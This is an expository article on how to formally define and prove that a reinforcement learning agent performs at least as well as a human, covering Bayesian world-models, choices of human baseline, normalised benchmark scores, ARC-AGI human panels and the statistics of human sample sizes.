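# Defining and proving that a reinforcement learning agent performs at least as well as a human

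## What it means to compare an agent with a human

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and a number called the reward, and it chooses later actions to collect more reward. Theorists mostly measure such an agent against the best possible behaviour in its surroundings, but they can also ask whether a human in the agent's place would have earned more. They must define this comparison precisely before they can prove anything about it, because the agent does not know its surroundings at the start and "in the agent's place" can mean several things. Most of the proofs use a general setting that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016)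 describes this setting in detail.

### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot. Its actions move motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history $h_{<t}$ contains all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$.

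A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each history, a probability for each next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives, for each history and action, the probability of the next observation and reward. Together they fix the probability of any history, by multiplication along the steps:

$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

A policy in this sense can act one way on short histories and quite differently on long ones, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, so a learning algorithm together with everything it will ever learn counts as a single policy. Environments are just as general. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it correctly labels the number of the current step as "prime" or "composite".

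Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes a more restrictive setting, a Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the last observation and the current action. Theorists often also assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other and so can recover from any mistake. The general setting doesn't guarantee recovery. It allows traps, which are situations from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Traps matter for a comparison with humans because part of being competent at a job is knowing which mistakes are permanent.

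### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so each step $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k\ge 0$, and the weights add up to a finite total. The value of a policy in an environment, from a given history, is the expected weighted reward from there on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

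The superscript of $V$ is the policy, the subscript is the environment, and the history is in the brackets. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do values. Without the division by $\Gamma_t$, every policy's value would shrink towards zero over time along with the remaining weights, and any agent would "match" any human in the limit.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. The formula then becomes $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected sum of $\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. Cohen and Hutter (2020) use this form in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

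Discounting also fixes how far ahead a comparison reaches. The $\varepsilon$-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the effective horizon is 44 steps if $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 steps if $\gamma=0.99$, regardless of the current step. With the weights $\gamma_k=k^{-2}$ instead, the horizon grows over time and is about 99 times the number of steps already taken. Leike proves that if two policies act alike throughout the effective horizon, their values differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever they do afterwards.

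The choice of discount can therefore determine whether the human or the agent has the higher value. Suppose a human spends 44 steps repairing a machine, earning nothing, and then earns 1 at every step. An agent leaves the machine broken and earns 0.02 at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the human's value is $0.9^{44}$, or about 0.01, which is lower than the agent's 0.02. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the human's value to about 0.64 and leaves the agent's unchanged.

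### An environment that the agent does not know

The value formula depends on the environment, but the agent does not know which environment it is in. The usual solution is Bayesian. The agent assigns a credence to each environment it considers possible, called a world-model, and updates these credences as evidence comes in.

Suppose a courier robot delivers one parcel per step and can go through an underpass or over a bridge. The reward is 1 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one. The robot has two world-models. The underpass gets a parcel there on time with probability 0.9 in the "clear" world and 0.2 in the "flooded" world. For the bridge, the probability is 0.6 in both worlds. The robot starts with credence one half in each world, and these credences are its prior. Averaged over the two worlds, the underpass gets a parcel there on time with probability 0.55.

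The robot tries the underpass and the parcel arrives on time. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each world by the probability of this outcome in that world, giving $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ for "clear" and $0.5\times0.2=0.10$ for "flooded", and then divides both by their sum. The new credences, called the posterior, are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the averaged chance of success on the next underpass trip rises to 0.77. If the parcel had been late, the credence in "clear" would have fallen to 0.11. A trip over the bridge would have left the credences unchanged, because its chance of success is the same in both worlds.

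The general form is the same calculation with more worlds. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, start from a class $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models with positive prior weights $w(\nu)$ that sum to 1. After a history the posterior weight is

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\;w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The agent's policy does not appear in the formula. The evidence is what the environment returned, given the actions, and the agent's own choice of action tells it nothing about the world. The mixture, written $\xi$, is the average of all world-models under the current weights. It is itself an environment, so a policy has a value in it, and Leike shows that this value is the average of the policy's values in the separate worlds:

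$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

The construction is still in use; *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes it as the starting point for agents that learn alongside other agents.

This reasoning is sound only if the true environment, written $\mu$, is among the world-models with non-zero prior probability, an assumption called realizability. If the underpass in fact floods on alternate days, neither of the robot's two world-models is correct, but its credences will still sum to 1, and it can become confident in a model that is wrong every other day. A larger class makes the assumption more likely to hold, and Leike regards it as weak if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment. However, a larger class also requires more computation. Veness and colleagues note that a naive mixture needs time at least proportional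 to the number of models to process each new piece of experience. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, concede that the assumption makes their own agent extremely intractable, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

If realizability holds and the agent follows a policy $\pi$ in the true environment, then with probability 1 the difference between $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ goes to zero, so the agent's estimate of how well it is doing converges to the truth. Leike stresses that this holds only for the policy the agent follows. A robot that always takes the bridge will correctly expect 0.6, but it will never revise its estimate of 0.55 for the underpass, whose true value is either 0.9 or 0.2. If the human would have used the underpass, the robot never finds out how the human would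 have done. To match a human, an agent needs some other source of evidence about the human's policy.

### The human as a policy, and the inequality

A person could operate the same robot, with the same camera pictures, log of past trips and two routes. For each history, this person has some probability of picking the underpass, so the person has a policy, written $\pi^h$. In a footnote, Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe that a human at a computer terminal is, in principle, a probability distribution over outputs given inputs, which the brain's wiring determines. Nobody could write that distribution down, but the definition does not require anyone to. An agent can sample from $\pi^h$ by asking the person to choose the next action.

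The condition that the human and the agent have equal observations is strict. A dispatcher who can see the underpass from the office window would use it when it is dry and take the bridge when it is not. If the underpass is equally likely to be dry or wet, the dispatcher delivers the first parcel on time with probability 0.75, while a robot whose policy uses only the log can reach at most 0.6. No policy in the defined sense can reproduce the dispatcher's choice, because it depends on information outside the history.

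With the human as a policy, "at least as good as a human" becomes an inequality between two values:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\ge\;V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^h$ is the human's, but the inequality doesn't specify which human. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery, though their mathematics applies equally to a mentor who is far from optimal. If the mentor is a poor driver, the proof is still valid, but it only guarantees that the agent drives at least as well as that poor driver.

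The subscript matters at least as much. Let the human always take the underpass and the robot always the bridge. The same two policies then give four different comparisons:

| Environment in the subscript | Robot | Human | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear world | 0.60 | 0.90 | fails |
| Flooded world | 0.60 | 0.20 | holds |
| Mixture, before any trip | 0.60 | 0.55 | holds |
| Mixture, after one on-time trip through the underpass | 0.60 | 0.77 | fails |

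Anyone who claims that the robot is better "in expectation" has to specify which average they mean, because an average over worlds expresses somebody's uncertainty. Researchers commonly interpret the prior over worlds as the agent's initial uncertainty, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) interpret it as the designer's in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

The inequality can be nearly worthless, depending on the history in the brackets. Suppose that on its first trip the robot drives down a flight of stairs and wrecks itself, so that every later reward is 0. A human who takes over the wreck also earns 0, so from that history onwards both sides are equal and the inequality holds. Evaluated from the empty history, before the first trip, the robot does worse than any human who avoids the stairs and delivers a parcel now and then. Regret, the total reward lost since the start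 relative to a reference policy, includes the loss from the accident, while a comparison from the agent's current position leaves it out.

We can also choose whether to compare the agent and the human over the whole discounted future or only over a fixed period, such as one working session. Because the history is random, the inequality may hold after some histories and fail after others. A guarantee therefore has to specify at which steps the inequality holds and with what probability.

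One published theorem shows how the blanks look when someone has filled them in. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter study an agent, BoMAI, that works in episodes of $m$ steps and sometimes lets a human mentor choose all the actions of an episode. Their result, under the name "Human-Level Intelligence", is

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\;V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i})-V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\;\ge\;0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

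where $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy and $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$. The human is the mentor, the environment is the true one, the history is the one that BoMAI itself has produced, and the value covers the undiscounted reward of a single episode. The limit means that for any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The theorem puts no number on "finitely many", and it assumes realizability for the mentor's policy as well as for the environment.

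Other papers define the comparison differently. The main capability theorem of *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) covers several mentors at once and includes a count of the exceptions. It shows that, starting from all but about $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps, the agent is competitive with the best mentor that has non-negligible weight. Leaving aside $\epsilon$ and constant factors, this is about 10,000 exceptions in the first million steps.

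### Why a human and not the optimum

The right-hand side uses $\pi^h$ rather than the best value that any policy could reach, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, because the best policy depends on the environment, which the agent does not know at first. An agent that attained $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ would do at least as well as any human with the same observations, but the courier's best policy is to take the underpass in the clear world and the bridge in the flooded one, and no single policy can start with both. Leike concludes more generally that an agent cannot act optimally while it is still learning which environment it is in. Even approaching the optimum eventually in every computable environment is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent that does so has to keep trying everything and ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, provided that near-maximal reward forever is not available.

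A human reference is easier to obtain than an optimal one, because we can record the rewards a person earns without knowing the optimum or even having a model of the environment. If a person has done the job for years without disaster, that is also evidence that a safe way of doing it exists.

Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent can fall short of the optimum without doing harm, so a theorem that only bounds the distance from the optimum cannot separate useful agents from damaging ones. As the threshold between benefit and harm, they use the baseline value, which is the value that results when nobody deploys an agent. This differs from a human reference because the baseline leaves the robot in the garage, whereas $\pi^h$ puts a person at its controls. If that person drives so badly that everyone would be better off with the robot in the garage, a robot that exactly matches the person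 satisfies the inequality and does the same damage.

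## Choosing the human reference and measuring it

Nobody can write down the human policy in the inequality, so researchers have to choose a stand-in for the human. They use a mentor the agent can ask, recordings of what people did, people's scores on the same task, or what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The same agent can pass with one reference and fail with another.

### What each reference offers

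The courier robot's mentor could be an experienced driver at a remote console. Whenever the robot asks, the driver picks the route, so the robot gets a sample of the human policy for its exact history, even if no driver has been in that situation before. Proofs about mentor-based agents, which a later section covers, rely on this access, but the driver has to stay on call. Marklund and colleagues mention a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, in which she compares the agent with one that hands every decision to the human.

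Recordings of human behavior can be used without keeping a person on call. A delivery company may already have logs from hundreds of drivers, and an agent can learn from them before its first trip. But the logs contain only situations the drivers encountered. If all the drivers avoided ice, for example, the logs contain no examples of how to recover from a skid on it.

Measuring a score, such as the share of parcels delivered on time, requires neither access to the person nor a model of how they decide. Researchers can measure it for a whole population and then choose the average person, an expert or the best of a panel as the reference. A person's average score over many attempts estimates $V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}$ in the inequality from the empty history, over the length of the test. It gives no information about the value from later histories. For example, if the robot gets a flat tyre halfway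 through a delivery, its performance from then on should not be compared with the average score of people who set out with four good tyres.

The last option is to use what would happen without the agent as the reference. This suits the question of whether to deploy an agent at all. It is also the hardest reference to observe, because once an agent is deployed, nobody can see what would have happened without it.

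### The world with no agent deployed

Marklund and colleagues give this last reference a formal definition. They use a Markov decision process whose reward function $r^*$ represents the designer's preferences over states. The process has one transition matrix for each action and an additional one, $P_\emptyset$, for the case in which no agent acts. People can keep working in the environment during that time, and $P_\emptyset$ includes the effects of their work. Starting from the state in which the agent would take over, this matrix generates a random trajectory of states, $H^{\emptyset}$. The baseline value is the expected discounted reward along it:

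$$V^{\emptyset}=\mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})\big],\qquad r^*_\gamma(s_0,s_1,\dots)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r^*(s_{t+1}).$$

The formula does not divide by the total weight, so with rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.9$ the value can be as high as 10. If an agent's expected return is below $V^{\emptyset}$, deploying it does more harm than good.

A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. To measure how bad a shortfall is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference, the orthogonal value:

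$$V^{\perp}=\mathbb{E}\big[r^*_\gamma(H^{\perp})\big].$$

Here $H^{\perp}$ is a random trajectory that is statistically independent of $r^*$ and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. The idea is that the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, because they have long arranged it to suit themselves and they evolved to need what was already there, such as oxygen. A trajectory independent of their preferences has none of these advantages.

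The degree of catastrophe is a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

This requires a drop all the way to the orthogonal value for $\eta=1$ and halfway there for $\eta=0.5$. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is above the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases but acknowledge contrived exceptions, such as a world in which human activity makes things worse.

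Their worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 cells that wraps around at the edges. The state is a position on the grid. One random cell, $S^+$, is the best place to be, and another, $S^-$, is the worst. If a cell $s$ is $d_+$ steps away from the best cell and $d_-$ steps away from the worst, its reward is

$$r^*(s)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_+^2}{50}\right)-\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d_-^2}{50}\right).$$

Before anyone knows where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are, every cell has an expected reward of 0, because each cell is as likely to be near one as near the other. A trajectory that is independent of the reward function therefore earns 0 on average, so $V^{\perp}=0$. The baseline trajectory does better because past human activity has already brought the state close to $S^+$ and, if no agent interferes, people move it one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in the starting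 cell forever would be worth about 4.1, and human progress adds about 3.7, so $V^{\emptyset}\approx7.8$.

An agent with an expected return of 3.9 is then 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that always chooses to stay where it is earns 4.1. It never moves the state to a worse cell, but it is still 0.47-catastrophic because it stops the progress that people would have made without it. The example also has little room for improvement, since no agent can earn more than 10, which is 2.2 above the baseline.

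It is hard to see why a drop from 7.8 to 0 on a grid is a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues also use an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A human player has spent a long time building a particular city that a designer wants. The game world has a billion cells, each containing one of 440 block types. A program that gives every arrangement of blocks the same probability needs only 12 symbols of Python, not counting a frame that all programs share, and a random arrangement almost certainly contains no usable building. Another program of at most 12 symbols is unlikely to do better, because it would have to describe the parks and houses that the designer wants. Such a short program is equally unlikely to describe the city that the designer hates most, which in the example consists of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore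 far below the baseline but well above the worst case, which a malicious agent would aim for.

This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues prove that a simple distribution can give only a small probability to any one complex state, but their bound contains a constant that varies with the language. Somebody could construct a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological and leave open whether simple states in ordinary languages are undesirable for some deeper reason.

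All of these expectations average over a prior, which Marklund and colleagues interpret as the designer's uncertainty. Some of this uncertainty is ordinary ignorance of how the environment works. They call the rest specification uncertainty, which exists because the designer could in principle write the environment's rules or their own preferences as a program but hasn't yet spent the time. All uncertainty about the reward function is specification uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues don't use the agent's beliefs as the prior because the designer chooses those beliefs as a component of the agent, which makes them part of what is being evaluated. An agent with absurdly optimistic beliefs would look harmless by its own prior. The agent's performance is also an average over every policy that the design process might produce, so it measures the process rather than one finished agent.

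### Human-normalised scores

A single reference value gives a threshold but no scale, which is why Marklund and colleagues use two. The usual score for comparing game-playing agents with people also has two reference points. If $A$ is the agent's average result in a game, $R$ the result of random play and $H$ the result of a human, the human-normalised score is

$$100\times\frac{A-R}{H-R}.$$

Random play gets 0 and the human gets 100. The score comes from research on Atari 2600 video games. According to *GDI* (2021), DQN, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, was the first agent to reach human-level control in many of these games by this measure. The score then became one of the most widely used measures in deep reinforcement learning.

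An agent scores above 100 exactly when it beats the human, but its distance from 100 depends on both reference points, which vary greatly between games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the values that Mnih and colleagues reported, which researchers still use. In Pong, random play earns −20.7 points and the human 14.6, so a perfect result of 21 gives a score of 118. In Boxing, random play earns 0.1 and the human 12.1, so the maximum of 100 points gives a score of about 830. The Boxing score is so much higher because the human was much further from the maximum in that game.

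Marklund and colleagues object to using random actions as the zero point of the scale. Random actions in Minecraft barely change the world, so their value is close to that of deploying no agent. In another environment they might be disastrous, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate the same level of harm everywhere.

Researchers disagree about how skilled the human player was. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* calls the reference scores "professional-human", while Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same baseline a beginner's. Toromanoff and colleagues looked up world records for 58 of the 61 games they evaluated and converted them to the usual scale. The records have a median of 4,400 and a mean of 99,300, while Rainbow, a successor to DQN, has a median of 200 and a mean of 800. They conclude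 that calling an agent superhuman for beating the usual baseline is misleading.

*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) replaces $H$ with the world record, so that 100 means equalling the record. This is a much harder test, but a record is the best of an unknown number of attempts, often by people who have practised one game for years. It is therefore much stronger evidence about the limits of human play than about the person an agent would replace.

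### Mean, median and capped mean

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks, and researchers have to combine the scores into one number. An agent with scores of 50, 60 and 700 in three games has a mean of 270 and a median of 60. Reporting the mean can make it look far better than a human, although the human beats it in two of the three games. The table compares it with an agent whose scores are more even.

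| Summary | Agent with 50, 60 and 700 | Agent with 95, 110 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 270 | 108 |
| Median | 60 | 110 |
| Mean after capping each score at 100 | 70 | 98 |
| Games at or above the human score | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The first agent is better by the mean but worse by every other summary. The same gap appears in the world records, where the mean is more than 22 times the median because a few games have enormous records.

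*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes the capped version, which counts any score above 100 as 100 and any score below 0 as 0. Its mean reaches 100 only if the agent at least equals the human in every game, so it fits a claim about all tasks better than the other averages do. However, it gives the same score to an agent that just equals the human in every game and one that is ten times better. The median can miss a failure in a single game. If the second agent in the table scored 0 instead of 95 in its worst game, its median would still be 110, while its capped mean would fall from 98 to 67.

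The inequality between two values compares expected rewards, but the mean of normalised scores is an expected reward only for someone who values the games in an unusual ratio. Dividing by $H-R$ gives one point in Boxing the same weight as about 5,800 points in Private Eye, where the human reference is 69,571. These weights come from the skill of the people who set the baseline, not from how much anyone cares about either game.

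### The human figures for ARC-AGI-2

The choice between an average person and a panel is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. Each participant received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved correctly. A puzzle stayed in the benchmark only if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within their first two attempts.

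The study produced several figures for human performance. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the benchmark, published two in its launch post, and the rest come from Chollet and colleagues.

| What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including those on puzzles that the researchers later rejected | 62% |
| Attempts on the selected puzzles, pooled | 66% |
| Attempts on the selected puzzles, aggregated by task | 75% |
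| Average of the human panel in the launch post | 60% |
| Share of puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

According to *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the length of tasks that AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, only very recent models score above 50% on the benchmark. A model that scores 90% is well above every average in the table but below the panel's 100%, so the result of the comparison depends on which reference is used.

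No single tester earned the 100%. It means that at least two people solved each puzzle, and different pairs solved different puzzles. If every person solved every puzzle with probability 0.6, independently, and ten people tried each one, at least two would succeed on 99.8% of the puzzles. The figure reaches 100% because the researchers removed the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. This rule can still keep some very hard puzzles. A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26% chance of being kept when ten people try it. An agent that scores 90% could therefore be better than every individual who took part and still score below the panel's 100%.

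The averages also have problems. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had limited time and earned money for each solution, so they had an incentive to skip a hard puzzle and look for an easier one. Skipping would lower the average even if the participant could have solved the puzzle. An evaluation set contains 120 tasks and a session covered 26 test grids on average, so probably no participant completed a whole set.

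Comparing panel figures across benchmarks can also mislead. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted the private tasks of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. In the launch post, the average falls from 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 to 60% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues write that the new puzzles require more thought. But the figure for "at least 2 humans" rises from 98% to 100%, as though the new puzzles were slightly easier for people.

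ARC Prize faced the same choice again with ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people from the general public. Agents score by completing levels in few actions, and were originally compared with the second-best human on each level. This made the scores depend on luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing that it could rule out the shortest solution, and a player who happened to choose well set the standard. In April 2026, the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median player. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that a strong level can offset a weak one. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

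A score of 100% now means that an agent completes every level at least as efficiently as the median human. Most of the testers' own runs fall short of this. In the foundation's figures for the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 runs (42%), although at least two people completed each game. An agent could therefore score below 100% and still complete more games than the average tester. This distinction matters less for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

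### How many people a baseline needs

Running an agent again is usually much cheaper than recruiting another person, so most studies have many agent runs and few people. Suppose that 16 people average 0.60 on a test and that an agent averages 0.68 over 400 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. It is $0.2/\sqrt{16}=0.05$ for the people and $0.2/\sqrt{400}=0.01$ for the agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

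$$0.08\pm1.96\sqrt{0.05^2+0.01^2}\;\approx\;0.08\pm0.10,$$

which runs from about −0.02 to 0.18. The agent may be considerably better than the average person or slightly worse. The more exact $t$-distribution, which allows for the small number of people, widens the interval to about −0.03 to 0.19.

The human scores contribute 96% of the variance under the square root. Increasing the number of agent runs from 400 to a million would shrink the interval's half-width only from 0.100 to 0.098. Increasing the number of people from 16 to 26 would make the interval just exclude zero if the averages stayed the same. A study needs about 56 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08.

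*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, recommends using a power calculation to choose the size of a human sample. A report that includes a human baseline has to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. The standard also notes that small and noisy human samples have been a frequent problem in machine learning benchmarks.

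A large study can still give imprecise estimates for individual tasks if few people try each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a study of 407 participants in which, on average, only nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If six out of ten people solve a puzzle, the 95% interval for its true solve rate extends roughly 30 percentage points in each direction. The average over all puzzles is much more precise, but a claim that an agent beats people on a particular puzzle is subject to this uncertainty.

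### Whom to recruit and under what conditions

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the recruits differ systematically from the people the claim is about, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Such a sample makes sense for a claim about people in general, but it would be a poor reference for surgery, where the alternative to the machine is a trained surgeon.

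*TasteVal* (2026) goes to the other extreme. It measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and its human reference is 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. Before starting, each was paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. The experts had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems. The same AI model wrote the code for both, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

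Taking the best attempt makes the reference depend on how many people tried. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.2, the better of two people scores 0.71 on average and the best of ten scores 0.91. The agent from the earlier calculation, with 0.68, beats the average person but scores below the average for the better of two, even though both references come from the same distribution. A fair comparison would give the agent as many attempts as there were people, or report the number of people alongside the score.

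*PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently AI systems play a fictional person, set its sample size during recruitment. Participants recruited others in five waves, which brought the total from 20 to 63. Recruitment stopped when a statistical test comparing the pool before and after each wave found no significant difference. This rule is weaker than it looks, because 53 of the final 63 people were in both of the last two pools, so the averages could hardly have differed much. Stable averages are also weak evidence that no group is missing from the sample. The sample leaned towards Korean nationals, and *PICon* acknowledges that this recruitment method limits how representative the sample is.

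Once a human baseline exists, other researchers reuse it for years. *Think Fast* uses the ARC-AGI-2 recordings to estimate how long people need for a puzzle, and its estimates run from 1.45 minutes at the 10th percentile to 19.93 minutes at the 90th. Papers have used the Atari human scores since 2015, inserting them into the formula as fixed numbers. Any error in $H$ then shifts all agents' scores in that game in the same direction. The error doesn't change how the agents rank within the game, but it does affect any claim that they beat the human, and averaging over more agents cannot remove it.

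## Choosing whose uncertainty the expectation averages over

A policy's value in a single environment is already an expectation because both the policy and the environment involve chance. When the true environment is unknown, we also take a weighted average over all the environments that might be true. The weights can be the agent's credences $w_A(\nu)$, the credences $w_H(\nu)$ of a human such as the user or the designer, or fixed numbers $w_U(\nu)$ that a mathematical rule assigns regardless of anyone's experience. "The agent performs at least as well as the human in expectation" can therefore mean any of four inequalities. The table leaves out the history.

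| Expectation taken in or over | Inequality |
|---|---|
| The true environment | $V^{\pi}_{\mu}\ge V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}$ |
| The agent's beliefs | $\sum_{\nu}w_A(\nu)V^{\pi}_{\nu}\ge\sum_{\nu}w_A(\nu)V^{\pi^h}_{\nu}$ |
| The human's or designer's beliefs | $\sum_{\nu}w_H(\nu)V^{\pi}_{\nu}\ge\sum_{\nu}w_H(\nu)V^{\pi^h}_{\nu}$ |
| A fixed universal prior | $\sum_{\nu}w_U(\nu)V^{\pi}_{\nu}\ge\sum_{\nu}w_U(\nu)V^{\pi^h}_{\nu}$ |

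Users want the inequality to hold in the true environment $\mu$. Researchers can test whether it does by running the agent and the human many times, but they can't calculate this in advance without knowing $\mu$.

If the environment could be any computable one, we can't expect the agent to do at least as well as the human in every environment, although that requirement would be simpler because it needs no weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. To see why, suppose the agent and the human act alike until the human turns left and the agent turns right. Some computable environment produces the same history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after a left turn and 0 forever after a right turn, so the agent does worse than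 the human there. To compare the two, we have to either exclude such environments, as worst-case methods do by considering only a limited set, or give them weights.

### When the average and the likelier world disagree

Suppose that there are only two possible worlds, A and B. The human's value is 0.5 in both. The agent's is 0.45 in A and 1.0 in B. Somebody with credence 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B expects the agent to get

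$$0.9\times0.45+0.1\times1.0=0.505,$$

which is slightly more than the human's 0.5, although the agent does worse in the likelier world. With credences of 0.95 and 0.05, the agent's expected value falls to 0.4775 and the human wins. The verdict changes at a credence of 10/11 in A, or about 0.91.

Two people can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the same agent matches the human. The average also doesn't show how likely the agent is to do better than the human. With a credence of 0.9 in A, that probability is 10%. If a company put one such agent in each of 1,000 cities, 900 like A and 100 like B, the agents would average 0.505. But if all the cities are in the same world, and that world is A, every agent does worse than the human it replaces.

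Evidence can settle the disagreement if the agent acts in ways that produce it. Each time the courier robot takes the underpass and arrives on time, the odds of "clear" against "flooded" are multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Three such trips raise an optimist's credence in "clear" from 0.5 to 0.99 and a pessimist's from 0.05 to 0.83. Trips over the bridge change neither credence.

### What the agent's own expectation guarantees

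Let $\pi^*_\xi$ be a policy that maximises value in the agent's mixture $\xi$. Then after every history

$$V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\;\ge\;V^{\pi^h}_{\xi}(h_{<t}).$$

The maximum is taken over all policies, including the human's, so in its own expectation the agent performs at least as well as any human, however skilled. This requires no learning and no knowledge of the human. If a designer gave the courier robot an unshakeable belief that the underpass is flooded, the robot would always take the bridge and, by its own reckoning, would do at least as well as every driver, including those who correctly use the dry underpass.

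There is a weak link to the truth. The agent's advantage over the human in the false worlds is at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1, so averaging over all worlds limits how far it can fall behind in the true one:

$$V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\frac{1-w_A(\mu)}{w_A(\mu)}.$$

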